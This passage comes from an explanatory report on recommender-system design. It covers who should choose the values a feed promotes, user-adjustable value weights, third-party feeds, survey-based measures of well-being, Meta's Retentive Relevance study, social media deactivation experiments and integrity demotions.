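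When a person with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, health conflicts with both control and privacy. Average effects can hide this kind of harm. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They cite research on YouTube's recommender that aims to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it, rather than for the average user. A platform could limit extreme exposure without diagnosing anyone, though the limit would also affect a dietitian who watches such videos for work. Letting users lift the limit would satisfy the dietitian, but the people most at risk might be the quickest to lift it.

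A feed can also satisfy each of its users and still be bad for society. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences was calmer than Twitter's but had fewer tweets from political opponents. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can turn a value up or down, for instance to a range based on the whole population, so that nobody can mute a competing value. This would take some control away from the user and make other people's present preferences the standard.

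Economists call the study of such problems social choice. They give each person a utility function, which assigns a number to how good an outcome is for that person, and then combine everyone's numbers into one. Choosing how to combine them is a moral choice. Suppose feed A is worth 9, 9 and 2 to three users, and feed B is worth 6 to each of them. Feed A scores higher if we add the numbers (20 to 18), but feed B scores higher if we judge each feed by its worst-off user (6 to 2).

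Stray and colleagues conclude that no method is entirely free of values, because somebody must decide what people vote on, whose preferences count, and which rights a vote cannot override. Preferences are also hard to measure, because people may be uninformed, addicted, or used to expecting little, and some will misstate their preferences to influence the result.

### Companies, legislatures and panels

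At most platforms, the company decides which values the recommender system promotes. It has the data and can test a change before releasing it, and somebody has to set the default. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares, a change no individual user could have made for the whole network.

The main objection is that the company chooses the questions used to justify its own decisions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try out different survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may have been the right policy, but choosing questions this way lets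 a company present its own decision as its users' judgment.

Companies may also exaggerate how much changes would harm their products. DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, but then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of nearly all US states. The article is not a neutral source, because it introduces an alternative feed that DiResta helped create.

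A legislature is elected, and it can represent people who don't use the platform but are affected by it. It can also bind all competitors at once, so that no company loses users by acting alone. Stray and colleagues mention a German law that sets certain requirements for diverse content on platforms, and some laws now give users a right to opt out of personalised ranking.

Turning a value into a rule that an engineer can follow and a regulator can check is difficult. Several bills have targeted "amplification", for example, but many definitions of the word cover any post that a feed shows. Giving governments more influence over what people read is also risky, particularly when political parties disagree about the values involved. A legislature therefore seems better placed to forbid specific harms and guarantee specific rights than to decide how much tradition or tolerance a feed should contain.

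A panel can bring in people the company would not otherwise consult, and give them time to hear evidence and one another. For example, in *Project HERMES*, researchers at KInIT, a Slovak research institute, sorted the groups that a recommender affects by how strongly it affected their values and how much influence they had over its design. They gave priority to groups that were strongly affected but had little say. Participants rated 31 values, adapted from the Stray list, on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group. They then discussed conflicts using realistic scenarios.

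The groups disagreed in fairly predictable ways. Business participants stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outsiders stressed well-being and the effects on society. Developers preferred values they could turn into technical requirements, such as accuracy and explainability. Knowing these differences is useful, but the researchers still need a rule for combining the top-ten lists into a decision, and the company still has to agree to follow the result.

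A citizens' assembly would avoid some of the bargaining between interest groups. It draws its members by lot from the whole population, gives them time with experts, and asks them for joint recommendations. A user jury does something similar on a smaller scale. Stray and colleagues think juries may offer a way forward but say such methods are not well developed. An assembly can't meet every time an engineer adjusts a weight, so it would be more useful for questions that stay the same for years, such as whether a platform may limit dieting videos for people who ask for them.

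### Letting users set the weights

The remaining option is to let users choose the values. People want different things from a feed, and someone who changes only their own feed needs less justification than a company that changes everyone's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether this is technically feasible.

Researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the text, images and links of a post from X, along with definitions of Schwartz's 19 values and two hand-labelled examples. The model rated how strongly the post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single annotator's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one person, on a task where people often disagree.

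The score of post i is then:

s(i) = Σ wᵥ · rᵥ(i)

Here rᵥ(i) is the model's rating for value v, and wᵥ is the weight the user gives that value, from −1 to 1. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, reputation to −0.5, and everything else to 0. A post rated 4 for caring and 0 for reputation scores 4. A post rated 5 for caring and 6 for reputation scores 5 − 3 = 2, so it ranks lower. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in an ordinary ranking formula, with values in place of predicted actions. The formula has no engagement term, but all the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so X had already selected them.

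One limitation of the rating scale is that a post attacking tradition gets a 0 for tradition, just like a post about football. A user who gives tradition more weight will see more posts in favour of it, but the formula won't rank posts attacking it below posts about football.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then re-ranked a sample of up to about 270 posts from each person's feed by one value they held strongly. Participants saw the top 20 re-ranked posts beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and chose which feed contained more of that value. They did this four times, with a different value each time. They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and 37% of participants were right all four times, compared with about 6% for guessing.

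Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants picked the right feed in 90% of trials for caring, but in 62% for independent action and 47% for not upsetting others. Posts about independence and novelty may be harder to notice because X's feed already contains many of them.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The researchers randomly allowed them to move one to five sliders, or all 19. Participants who changed one slider recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Recognition did not fall much further as the number rose, and the planned test for a steady decline was not statistically significant. The researchers found the drop after the first slider in a later, exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. A plausible explanation is that no single value stands out in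 a feed ranked by several at once. People with more sliders did not report significantly more effort, although some of those with all 19 complained of too much choice.

The researchers also compared the users' order with X's, for the 47 people who could move every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The n posts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The score is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The average across 188 feeds was 0.06, so the two rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected if one had been shuffled.

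Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But the result shows only that the sliders changed the order of the posts substantially, not that the new order was better, since sorting the same posts alphabetically would also give a tau near zero. The recognition test has the same limitation, because the researchers asked people which feed matched their settings, not which one they would rather read. Each person also used the system for only one session, so it is unknown whether people would stay with such a feed for months.

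### Why few people use controls

Even good sliders achieve little if few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised reported that at most a few per cent of users use any control over ranking other than following accounts. Better placement and reminders can help, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, according to an internal document from 2021. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The default increased use of the feature nearly 50-fold, but about two-thirds of people reversed it. People will apparently change a setting if they dislike its effect and can see where to change it.

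User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a control works. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with controls were happier with their feed even though the controls had random effects. A company could therefore calm its critics with little effort by adding controls that don't work, so outside reviewers should test what a control does to the feed.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that lets users of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, describe in words what they want to see more of or avoid. The software compares each upcoming video with these descriptions, and when a match is unclear, it asks the user during scrolling. If someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass suggests a new preference. It also periodically summarises what the person has been watching.

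Compass then influences YouTube's algorithm from outside. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants, it searches for such videos in a background tab and plays and likes them, so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If this is too slow, it inserts matching videos directly, and it removes those the user wants to avoid.

Fifteen people, mostly young adults whom the researchers knew or reached by word of mouth, used the system over ten days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version that put the same preferences on a separate page and had no prompts or continuous adjustment.

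| Average per person | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease-of-use score (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One person in the comparison group forgot the system existed. The difference in refinements is large enough to be convincing even with 15 people, and most refinements happened within the feed. The better match is harder to interpret, because Compass also steered YouTube far more often and inserted 107 videos itself. Some of the improvement would probably have occurred even if users hadn't reflected at all. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences were not statistically significant.

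### Feeds chosen from other people

Users who don't want to adjust anything can choose a feed that someone else designed. Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a program that an outsider runs, and the program returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which recommends academic papers and had about 1,000 visitors a day in 2025.

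Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* that Bluesky has more than 100,000 custom feeds and over 45 million users. Supporters of these third-party services, known as middleware, hope that a civil rights group or a trusted newspaper could offer a feed based on its own values, and that competition would weaken the platform's power over what people see. Critics worry about privacy, because more organisations would handle users' data, and about who would pay.

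Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build tools for them. They found volunteers who paid for servers themselves and got little feedback from readers. Most feeds simply match keywords. Earlier research found that third-party tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. To match Bluesky's recommendations, outsiders would need the detailed data it keeps on how people use posts. So far, the system offers a wide choice of topics but far fewer ranking methods.

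Two newer projects aim to change that. AT Protocol's *MySky*, by Jonathan Stray, describes a Bluesky feed that he helped build and that had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026. A settings panel shows every stage of the ranking, from the sources of posts to the final adjustments for variety. The feed scores posts for predicted engagement and for constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. Users can change the balance between the two.

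Attie, an app from Bluesky's former chief executive, builds a feed from a request in ordinary language. It was in private testing in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026). Users don't need to understand sliders or code to make such a request, but participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences.

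### The charge of paternalism

Critics can call ranking for values paternalistic, because somebody else decides what is good for the user, and political, because people on the left and right may disagree about how much weight tradition or equality deserves. They can argue that ranking by engagement at least respects what people choose to do.

The usual reply is that engagement ranking favours some values too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in the ordinary X feeds of 47 participants, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14, and values with a social focus averaged 1.55. Pleasure and stimulation scored highest, at 8.86 and 7.13.

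These figures show that the feed is not neutral in content, but not that the algorithm is the cause. The researchers had no chronological feed or sample of all posts for comparison, and people may post more about pleasure than about justice. Pleasure and stimulation are also two of the three values on which the language model did worse than a human annotator, though the gap was small compared with the difference between the scores.

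The reply doesn't depend entirely on those measurements, because a company that ranks by clicks has already decided that clicks should count. But this shows only that ranking by engagement isn't neutral. It gives no reason to prefer any particular set of values instead, and a company could use the same argument to defend promoting its owner's politics.

Letting users set their own weights answers the objection better. When participants adjusted the sliders, their feeds gained more posts about concern for others than about personal success. Nobody had told them what to prefer, though they had just completed a long questionnaire about their values, which may have made them more high-minded than usual.

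Most users never open the settings, so they get a default that someone else chose, and that default is open to the charge of paternalism. MySky gives engagement and constructiveness equal weight unless the user changes them. This is as much a judgement about what people should read as any weight at X or Facebook, but MySky's users can see it and reverse it.

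## Measuring well-being and what users want on reflection

A company that wants its default feed to improve people's lives needs a way to tell whether the feed does so. The easiest evidence to collect is what people do. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed" and the ones people report "stated". Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, on the assumption that people who keep watching are getting something worthwhile.

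### How more time can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

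Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and compares reading posts with other uses of the time. While system 2 is still interested, each post is worth v̄ to it on average. The time each post takes would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. After every post, system 2 remains interested with probability q. System 1 wants another post with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness", and when it does, the user moves on to the next post without making a decision.

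A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v̄ − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

Net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

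If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit. Moreishness makes sessions longer and reduces the benefit. The following figures are invented, with W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Average posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

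A platform that looked only at session length would choose the fourth row, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length always has this result when the platform changes only moreishness. If the platform increases moreishness any further, the user abruptly quits, even though session length had been rising steadily. The platform could also have reached 7.5 posts per visit by making its content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.87 and p at 0. The user's net benefit would then have been 3.75, but the platform could not tell the two cases apart from average session length alone.

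The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to make its users better off. Changing the business model alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the platform would still misinterpret users' behaviour. But if moreish posts are also more enjoyable, increasing engagement in the model helps users up to a point and then harms them.

The model assumes that users can predict, on average, how much a visit will be worth, and that past use doesn't change users, as it would in an addiction. It also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, a moral assumption that someone who enjoys an unplanned hour of silly videos might reject.

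Real behavioural data may overrepresent impulses for another reason. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. An algorithm trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions best. It then shows people posts that provoke more of them, and those reactions become its next training data. Lerman does not test this theory experimentally.

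### What people say their use is worth

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but their answers depend heavily on the question. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a national survey that asked some Americans how much they would pay to use Facebook for a month, and others how much someone would have to pay them to stop. Among users, the median answers were $5 and $99, a ratio of about one to twenty. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but typically only about twice as much.

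Sunstein distrusts both figures. People who offer $5 may be protesting a charge for something that has always been free, and people who name a price for quitting may not think about what else the money could buy. Some people may also offer little because they consider their time on Facebook wasted, though Sunstein adds that people don't regret all wasted time, since some of it is rest.

Sunstein also discusses a 2020 study in which the economist Hunt Allcott and others recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to leave for a month. Beforehand, the median price people asked for leaving was $100. Those who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. Yet the median price they asked for a second month was still about $86. They may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it a little. Or Facebook may give people things they value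 that don't improve their mood, such as knowledge of politics, which fell among those who left. In that case, a feed that maximised happiness would give users less of something they care about.

In another study that Sunstein reviews, American college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The students seem to have used the apps partly because being the only one absent was worse. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, an article about the annual report of the same name, notes that nobody has replicated this study. If the result holds, a survey about someone's own feed would miss the problem, because the feed may be the best option for someone whose friends are all on the app.

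In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues suggest that a platform could show people a summary of what it had recommended over the past month and how they had used it, give them time to think, and then ask how well this matched their goals. Their answers would be more informed than judgements of single posts made while scrolling, because they would be reviewing a whole month with the evidence in front of them. But few users would probably take the time, and those who did might be unusually reflective.

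### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Viewing time is highly reliable because software can record almost perfectly how long a post stays on someone's screen. But as Stray and colleagues point out, if older people read more slowly, viewing time will exaggerate how satisfied they are. The question "Does this app improve your life?" is clearly about the right subject, but the same person might answer it differently on Monday and Friday.

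To check whether a measure is valid, researchers ask whether it covers the whole concept. A well-being survey that asked only about mood would not. They also check whether the measure agrees with other accepted measures. In 2019, Facebook asked users whether comments were of high or low quality, and the comments they rated highly also scored lower on measures of bullying, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But a new measure should not agree too closely with an old one. If answers to "Was this worth your time?" matched likes exactly, the company would learn nothing new by asking.

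Even a valid measure can stop working once a company optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law. When a school teaches to the test, for example, its scores become a worse measure of what pupils know. Clicks were a reasonable sign of interest until platforms ranked by them and publishers wrote headlines to attract them. YouTube responded in 2012 by adding watch time to its target. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run.

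A measure can fail in this way even when nobody cheats. Long sessions may usually indicate good content, but a platform that searches millions of posts for the ones that make sessions longest will also find exceptions, which people keep watching without gaining anything. A company therefore needs a second measure, kept out of the ranking formula, to see when the two diverge.

### Asking about a post or about a person

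Item-level surveys, which ask about one post, can clarify ambiguous behaviour. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Platforms also usually choose the users and posts for these surveys at random, whereas a small minority of users supplies most likes and comments. But a platform can ask only a tiny fraction of users about a tiny fraction of posts, and a ranking formula needs a number for every post it considers.

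Companies fill the gap by training a model on the survey answers they collect. The model predicts a user's answer from the post, the user's history and behaviour such as likes and viewing time, so it can estimate how any user would answer about any post. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used item-level surveys in this way. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

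At that level, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers, so they are a poor guide to how one person will judge one post. They are more useful for choosing from a large pool. If predicted and actual answers both follow a bell curve, people's actual answers for the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Some of the error is unavoidable because a single person's answer is unreliable. But several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects than others, so a model that does well on cats may do badly on politics, where mistakes matter more.

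The wording of survey questions also matters. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and users seldom choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to distinguish good posts from adequate ones. YouTube has therefore used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with most of the options at the positive end. Still, the "worth your time" question can be useful. When Facebook used predicted answers to it to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

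User-level surveys, which ask about a person's overall experience, mood or attitudes, can detect harms that are hard to find in any single post. A message that looks harmless to a moderator may be part of a campaign of harassment by a former partner. Meta has therefore asked Facebook and Instagram users what they encountered over the previous seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. One such survey in 2020 found that recent changes to Instagram had made the bullying people reported less severe, although just as many people reported it, which counting removed posts would probably not have shown.

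Changes to ranking can affect reports of specific experiences, but they seldom change broad measures much. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 SD after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, a company needs survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group, and for 0.02 SD it needs about 39,000. When Instagram hid the number of likes, people's reports of feeling worse after comparing themselves with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

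Some platforms survey users about their last visit when they next open the app. These surveys cover more than one post, and a change in ranking is likely to affect the answers sooner than it would affect life satisfaction.

### Meta's Retentive Relevance survey

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, describe the whole process of turning a survey question into a ranking signal in *Retentive Relevance* (2026). They wanted to predict whether people would return to a feed of recommended videos. They reasoned that a question about the future would predict this better than one about the video just seen, so they asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

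The team first interviewed eight Americans, half of them infrequent users, for about 30 minutes each. Participants explained what they thought the question meant, which video they had in mind and how they chose their answer. Seven consistently distinguished the question from two other questions Meta was testing, about whether the video matched their interests and whether it was worth their time. Eight people are enough to expose a confusing question, but not to show that people in other countries understand it the same way.

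Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. It translated the question into local languages and back again to check the meaning. The survey appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. Other users answered the two alternative questions under the same conditions.

People who answer surveys differ from those who dismiss them. The researchers estimated each person's chance of answering from their age, region, activity and time on the platform, and gave more weight to people who were less likely to answer. If one group answers half as often as another, each of its answers counts twice as much. This corrects only for the traits used in the estimate, so people who dismiss surveys because the app annoys them may still be underrepresented.

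The researchers then tested whether the answers helped predict who would watch more than a minimal number of recommended videos the next day. A model that used people's past behaviour, the content and their demographics was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding "worth your time" left it at 78.0%, and adding the question about interests gave 78.2%, not a significant improvement. Among people with little history on the platform, the question about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

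To use the question in ranking, the team trained a model to predict whether someone would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. If p̂ is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking changed as follows:

Final score = original score + α, if p̂ > 0.76

Final score = original score − β(0.38 − p̂), if p̂ < 0.38

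The numbers α and β set the size of the adjustments, and videos between the two thresholds kept their original score. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of predictions above it would be correct. For the lower threshold, they aimed for only 60%, so about two in five demotions would go against what the user would have said.

Meta tested the new formula on live users for 14 days.

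| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues call these percentage-point changes, but sessions per user is a count, so they are probably percentage changes. If so, sessions rose by about 3 in 10,000. The much larger falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are the best evidence that the change benefited users. The researchers list only statistically significant results, so readers can't tell what else they measured.

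Bakhshi and colleagues argue that the approach can resolve the conflict between growth and responsibility. But people who say they intend to return are predicting their own behaviour, and a smoker can correctly predict buying another packet tomorrow while wishing not to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may return to a feed they find hard to stop scrolling as long as it leaves them slightly better off than staying away, even though a better feed might benefit them far more.

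The researchers take the failure of "worth your time" to predict return as evidence that their own question is better, and for predicting return it is. But the failure could also mean that coming back is a poor proxy for getting something worthwhile. The low bar that "worth your time" sets may also explain the result, because a question that most people answer similarly cannot predict much.

The study did not measure well-being. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return and a two-week test do not establish longer-term value to users. Meta could check for this value by running a user-level survey after several months, among people with and without the new ranking.

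### Does using social media make people unhappy?

The largest experiment on this question came from the partnership between Meta and outside academics that also ran the 2020 feed experiments. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who would accept $25 a week to deactivate their accounts. They randomly assigned 27% to stay off for the six weeks before the US election and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Because everyone deactivated, both groups knew the study was about quitting, which reduces the risk that people reported feeling better because they thought they should.

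Participants then said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. On a combined index, the longer break from Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.060 SD and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, an average psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27 SD. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

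Phone data showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of theirs on other apps. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if people put their phones away.

Smaller trials have found larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two prominent critics of social media, cite an analysis of 32 trials in their chapter of the *World Happiness Report* (2026). They dispute an earlier analysis by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, who found no clear benefit. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean people improved when they used social media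 less.

| Evidence | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Emotional state | 0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Emotional state | 0.041 |
| May and colleagues, 10 trials | Depression | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| 32 trials cited by Haidt and Rausch | Depression | 0.19 |
| The same 32 trials | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| The same 32 trials | Well-being | 0.22 |
| Ferguson, 27 studies | Mixed | 0.088 (−0.018 to 0.197) |

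Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very different studies. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175), while longer ones made them feel better (0.156). The criticism is reasonable, since a short break may cause something like withdrawal. But critics who divide up a dataset after seeing the results can also find patterns that are due to chance.

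The difference between the small trials and the large experiment is harder to explain. The small trials averaged about 150 to 170 people each. Their participants often cut down on several apps at once, which left them fewer substitutes. The comparison group usually carried on as before, so only the group that cut down had reason to expect an improvement. Results also vary. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, young adults who were heavy users of social media reduced their use but showed no significant improvement in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional well-being.

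Meta ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, in 2020, and a lawsuit later made it public. According to Haidt and Rausch, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta stopped the research and said that negative media coverage had tainted the results. Participants' expectations are a problem in studies like this, but if Meta believed they had distorted the result, it could have run a better experiment.

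### The dispute over adolescents

Few of these experiments involved children, so the debate about adolescents relies more on surveys. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) summarises data on 15-year-olds in 47 countries. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, out of 10, than girls who used it for less than an hour. Among boys outside Western Europe, the ratings of these two groups were essentially the same.

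Psychologists disagree about whether social media use causes mental health problems in young people or results from them. Candice Odgers argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cites do not show that the effect runs only in that direction. They point to research that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and found that heavy use predicted later symptoms such as depression and anxiety. Some studies find effects in both directions. Following people over time shows which came first, but something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both the heavy use and the symptoms.

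Haidt and Rausch also cite studies finding that mental health worsened where fast internet arrived in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, especially among young people. These studies avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. But fast internet also brought games, streaming and pornography, so the studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

Researchers also disagree about whether effects of this size matter. Haidt and Rausch estimate that if young adults cut down on social media for two weeks, about a third fewer would have probable depression. They use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation (SD) of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, or about 1.5 points, reduces the share below 41 from about 7.7% to 5.0%. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on everyone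 improving by the same amount and on the results of small trials applying to the whole population. With the 0.06 SD improvement from the Facebook experiment, the share would fall by about a tenth.

Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy users are at risk, particularly in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and that heavy use explains an important part, but far from all, of the decline in young people's well-being there. Expert reviews have not settled the matter. In another chapter of the same report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three influential reports on adolescents and found that the three shared less than 1% of their sources.

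### What this implies about ranking

None of these experiments changed the ranking. Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the algorithm's choices, friends' posts, comments and like counts all at once, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. Students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, but as Allcott and colleagues note, Facebook did not yet have a news feed, so feed ranking could not have caused the harm.

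A platform's ranking can have a larger effect on well-being than leaving the platform does. Suppose that contact with friends on Facebook improves people's emotional state by 0.10 SD and the ranking worsens it by 0.16 SD. Leaving would then improve it by 0.06 SD, as in the experiment, but fixing the ranking could improve it by much more. The ranking might instead make people happier than a chronological feed would, and the harm might come from something else.

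Helliwell and colleagues report that in Latin American surveys, people who used platforms mainly for communication tended to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be less satisfied with their lives. The feeds may not be the cause, because those platforms also have more influencers and may attract different people. Experimental evidence on ranking itself is limited. Twitter's algorithm made readers angrier just after they read the posts it selected, but experiments with redesigned feeds have not found changes in overall well-being.

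Research on social media use in general gives designers reason to measure social comparison as well as life satisfaction, and to analyze young women on Instagram separately. An experiment should then change only the ranking and leave friends, messages and like counts as they are. To detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations on young women, the company would need survey answers from about 9,800 of them in each group.

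## Building signals for integrity and agreement across groups

Scams, slurs and stolen videos are easier to handle in a ranking formula than well-being, because a platform can look for them in the post itself and score the post before anyone sees it. Platforms first looked for such content to delete it, but they now also use the scores in ranking.

### From removing posts to ranking them lower

Moderators remove posts that break a rule, but many posts come close without breaking one, such as a hint that a vaccine is poison. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. If so, a stricter rule mostly creates a new limit for people to approach. Ranking posts lower as they get closer to the limit takes away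 the extra engagement that rewards people for approaching it.

Demoting a post raises different questions of fairness than removing it. When a platform removes a post, the author can read the rule and dispute the decision. A demoted post may break no rule, and its author sees only that few people responded, which could also mean the post was dull. A mistaken demotion harms the author less than a mistaken deletion would, but platforms can make many more of these mistakes because they usually require less certainty to demote a post than to delete it. The harm also adds up if software regularly misreads someone's dialect as abuse, because that person loses part of their audience each time.

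Notifying authors of a demotion is also harder, because every post in a ranked feed sits below some other post and there is no natural point at which it counts as demoted. A platform could estimate each post's audience with and without the integrity signals, and notify the author when the signals reduce it by more than, say, half. Detailed notices would help spammers learn what the software fails to detect, so the platform might give the reason but not the exact score.

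### Making a quality signal

Platforms get quality scores from paid human raters, from classifiers (programs trained on human labels to sort posts into categories), or from fixed rules. Much of the work comes before the programming, as in the case of hate speech.

The first task is to write a definition, and the law supplies only part of one. German criminal law punishes incitement to hatred against ethnic and religious groups, while the US Constitution protects most such speech unless it is a threat or incites imminent violence. A company with a single worldwide definition will either demote speech that is lawful in one country or ignore speech that is criminal in another. Any company must also decide which groups its definition protects, including whether immigrants or supporters of a party count, and how to treat someone who quotes a slur to condemn it. Lawyers can answer some of these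 questions, but others need people who know the society, since a remark about a family's traditional occupation may be a caste insult in India and mean nothing to a reader in Ohio.

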